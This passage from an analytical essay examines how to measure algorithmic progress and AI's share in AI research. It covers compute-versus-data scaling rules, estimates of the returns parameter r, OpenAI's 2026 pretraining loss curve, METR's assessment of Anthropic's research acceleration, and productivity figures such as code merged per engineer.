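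The balance between model size and data is an example from human research. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending most extra compute on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that the amount of data should grow just as fast as model size. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules are about equally efficient at the scales of the original experiments and diverge only at larger scales. Later studies traced the first rule's error partly to the small size of the models tested. Scoring both rules at that size would have given an automatic search no good basis for choosing the better one.

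The transformer is a less discouraging case because it was already about eight times as efficient as the LSTM in the smallest comparison. A small-scale search able to write a transformer could have selected it, though it would have underestimated its value. Searching on small models may therefore find some of the most important improvements, provided they already help at small scale. Scoring each candidate at two or three sizes would also show whether its advantage grows with size, though the largest size would use most of the compute.

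Scale also affects estimates of $r$. A new method's benefit often grows after its discovery because laboratories use it in larger training runs. This growth inflates estimates of algorithmic progress, and it would mostly stop if hardware were fixed. Davidson thinks the resulting error is small, because companies probably compare each model with one from only a few months or a year earlier. In an example with invented numbers, a new model needs $3\times10^{25}$ calculations, while the previous year's algorithms would have needed $10^{26}$ to match it, a 3.3-fold gain. With compute held at the previous year's level, the gain is 2.5-fold.

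Even that difference could change the conclusion. If research inputs tripled over the same year, the first figure would give $r=1.10$, which implies acceleration, while the corrected figure would give $r=0.83$, which implies a slowdown. These numbers are only illustrative, but a modest error can have this effect when $r$ is near 1.

Measured gains in algorithmic efficiency also depend on the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at any scale, according to the estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use. A series of ever-larger models of this type, with the same algorithm and only more compute, seems to gain 63 per cent in algorithmic efficiency each year when compared with an LSTM, but gains nothing after the initial factor of two when compared with an ordinary transformer.

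### OpenAI's loss curve

The newest evidence comes from OpenAI's own models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published their pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. This loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. In an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

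*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. This forecast does not show that AI caused the improvement in 2026.

One plausible explanation for the apparent acceleration requires little help from AI. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and then use the computing power that had built up in the meantime. The earlier part of the curve fits this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. After such a long period with almost no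 progress, a return to the normal rate would look like a sharp acceleration.

The measurements also have weaknesses. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, and OpenAI says there is not much of it. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not account for a change in how the models divide text into tokens. But that change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it can't explain a break in 2026.

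Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) makes the same point about loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which presents Anthropic's loss curve. A search that improved reinforcement learning could therefore speed up AI progress without changing the loss curve.

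### Measurements of AI's share in research

METR staff also spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

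That guess is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a later comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration could be a delayed form of one that OpenAI had a year earlier. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and coding agents were still too weak to explain the change. If AI assistance had added a further doubling, one might expect OpenAI's progress to have sped up twice by now, but nostalgebraist sees only one speedup at each company.

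*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's study found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This counts against a strict compute limit at the current pace, although Anthropic's compute was not fixed. It is weaker evidence about a future with far more AI labour, because a limit that barely matters when labour doubles could matter a great deal when labour grows a hundredfold.

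Other figures describe how much researchers use AI. Cunningham and colleagues collect several:

- Technical workers in a METR survey estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.
- Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview gives a self-reported gain of about 4 times.
- The amount of code that each Anthropic engineer merges per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and mid-2026.
- At OpenAI, the share of research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months.

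Research progress does not necessarily rise as much as code output. If coding took half a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, the partial speed-up formula would give a total gain of 1.78. Thomas Kwa argues in a note listed in METR's *Notes* that the eightfold rise implies a gain of more than 2 for individual researchers. Both figures can be right because the formula assumes people keep doing the same mix of work, while researchers with fast coding tools can choose projects that need more code.

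These measures do not isolate the effect of automated algorithm search. The loss curve reflects data and compute as well as algorithms. The index scores also reflect reinforcement learning, and the productivity figures cover everything a coding model does, including fixing bugs and drawing graphs. In a July 2026 document on measuring AI's contribution to research, METR (2026) lists AlphaEvolve among the relevant evidence but says the size of such contributions is hard to judge against human effort. It adds that reports favour successes, so they show little about how often a search fails.

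The 1 per cent saving from AlphaEvolve's kernel is much easier to interpret, because it compares training time with and without a known change, but it does not show how much Google gained by using automated search. If engineers would have found an equally good rule three months later, the search gained three months of that saving, about a quarter of 1 per cent of a year's training time, plus the engineers' time and minus the cost of running the search. Measuring the general effect would require giving similar research teams the same compute, letting only some of them use automated search, and testing what they find on large models. Cunningham and colleagues propose a related experiment, in which laboratories would randomly vary teams' labour and compute, but note that it would be expensive. They also ask laboratories to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces, which would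 cost less but would not show how soon people would have made the same advances.
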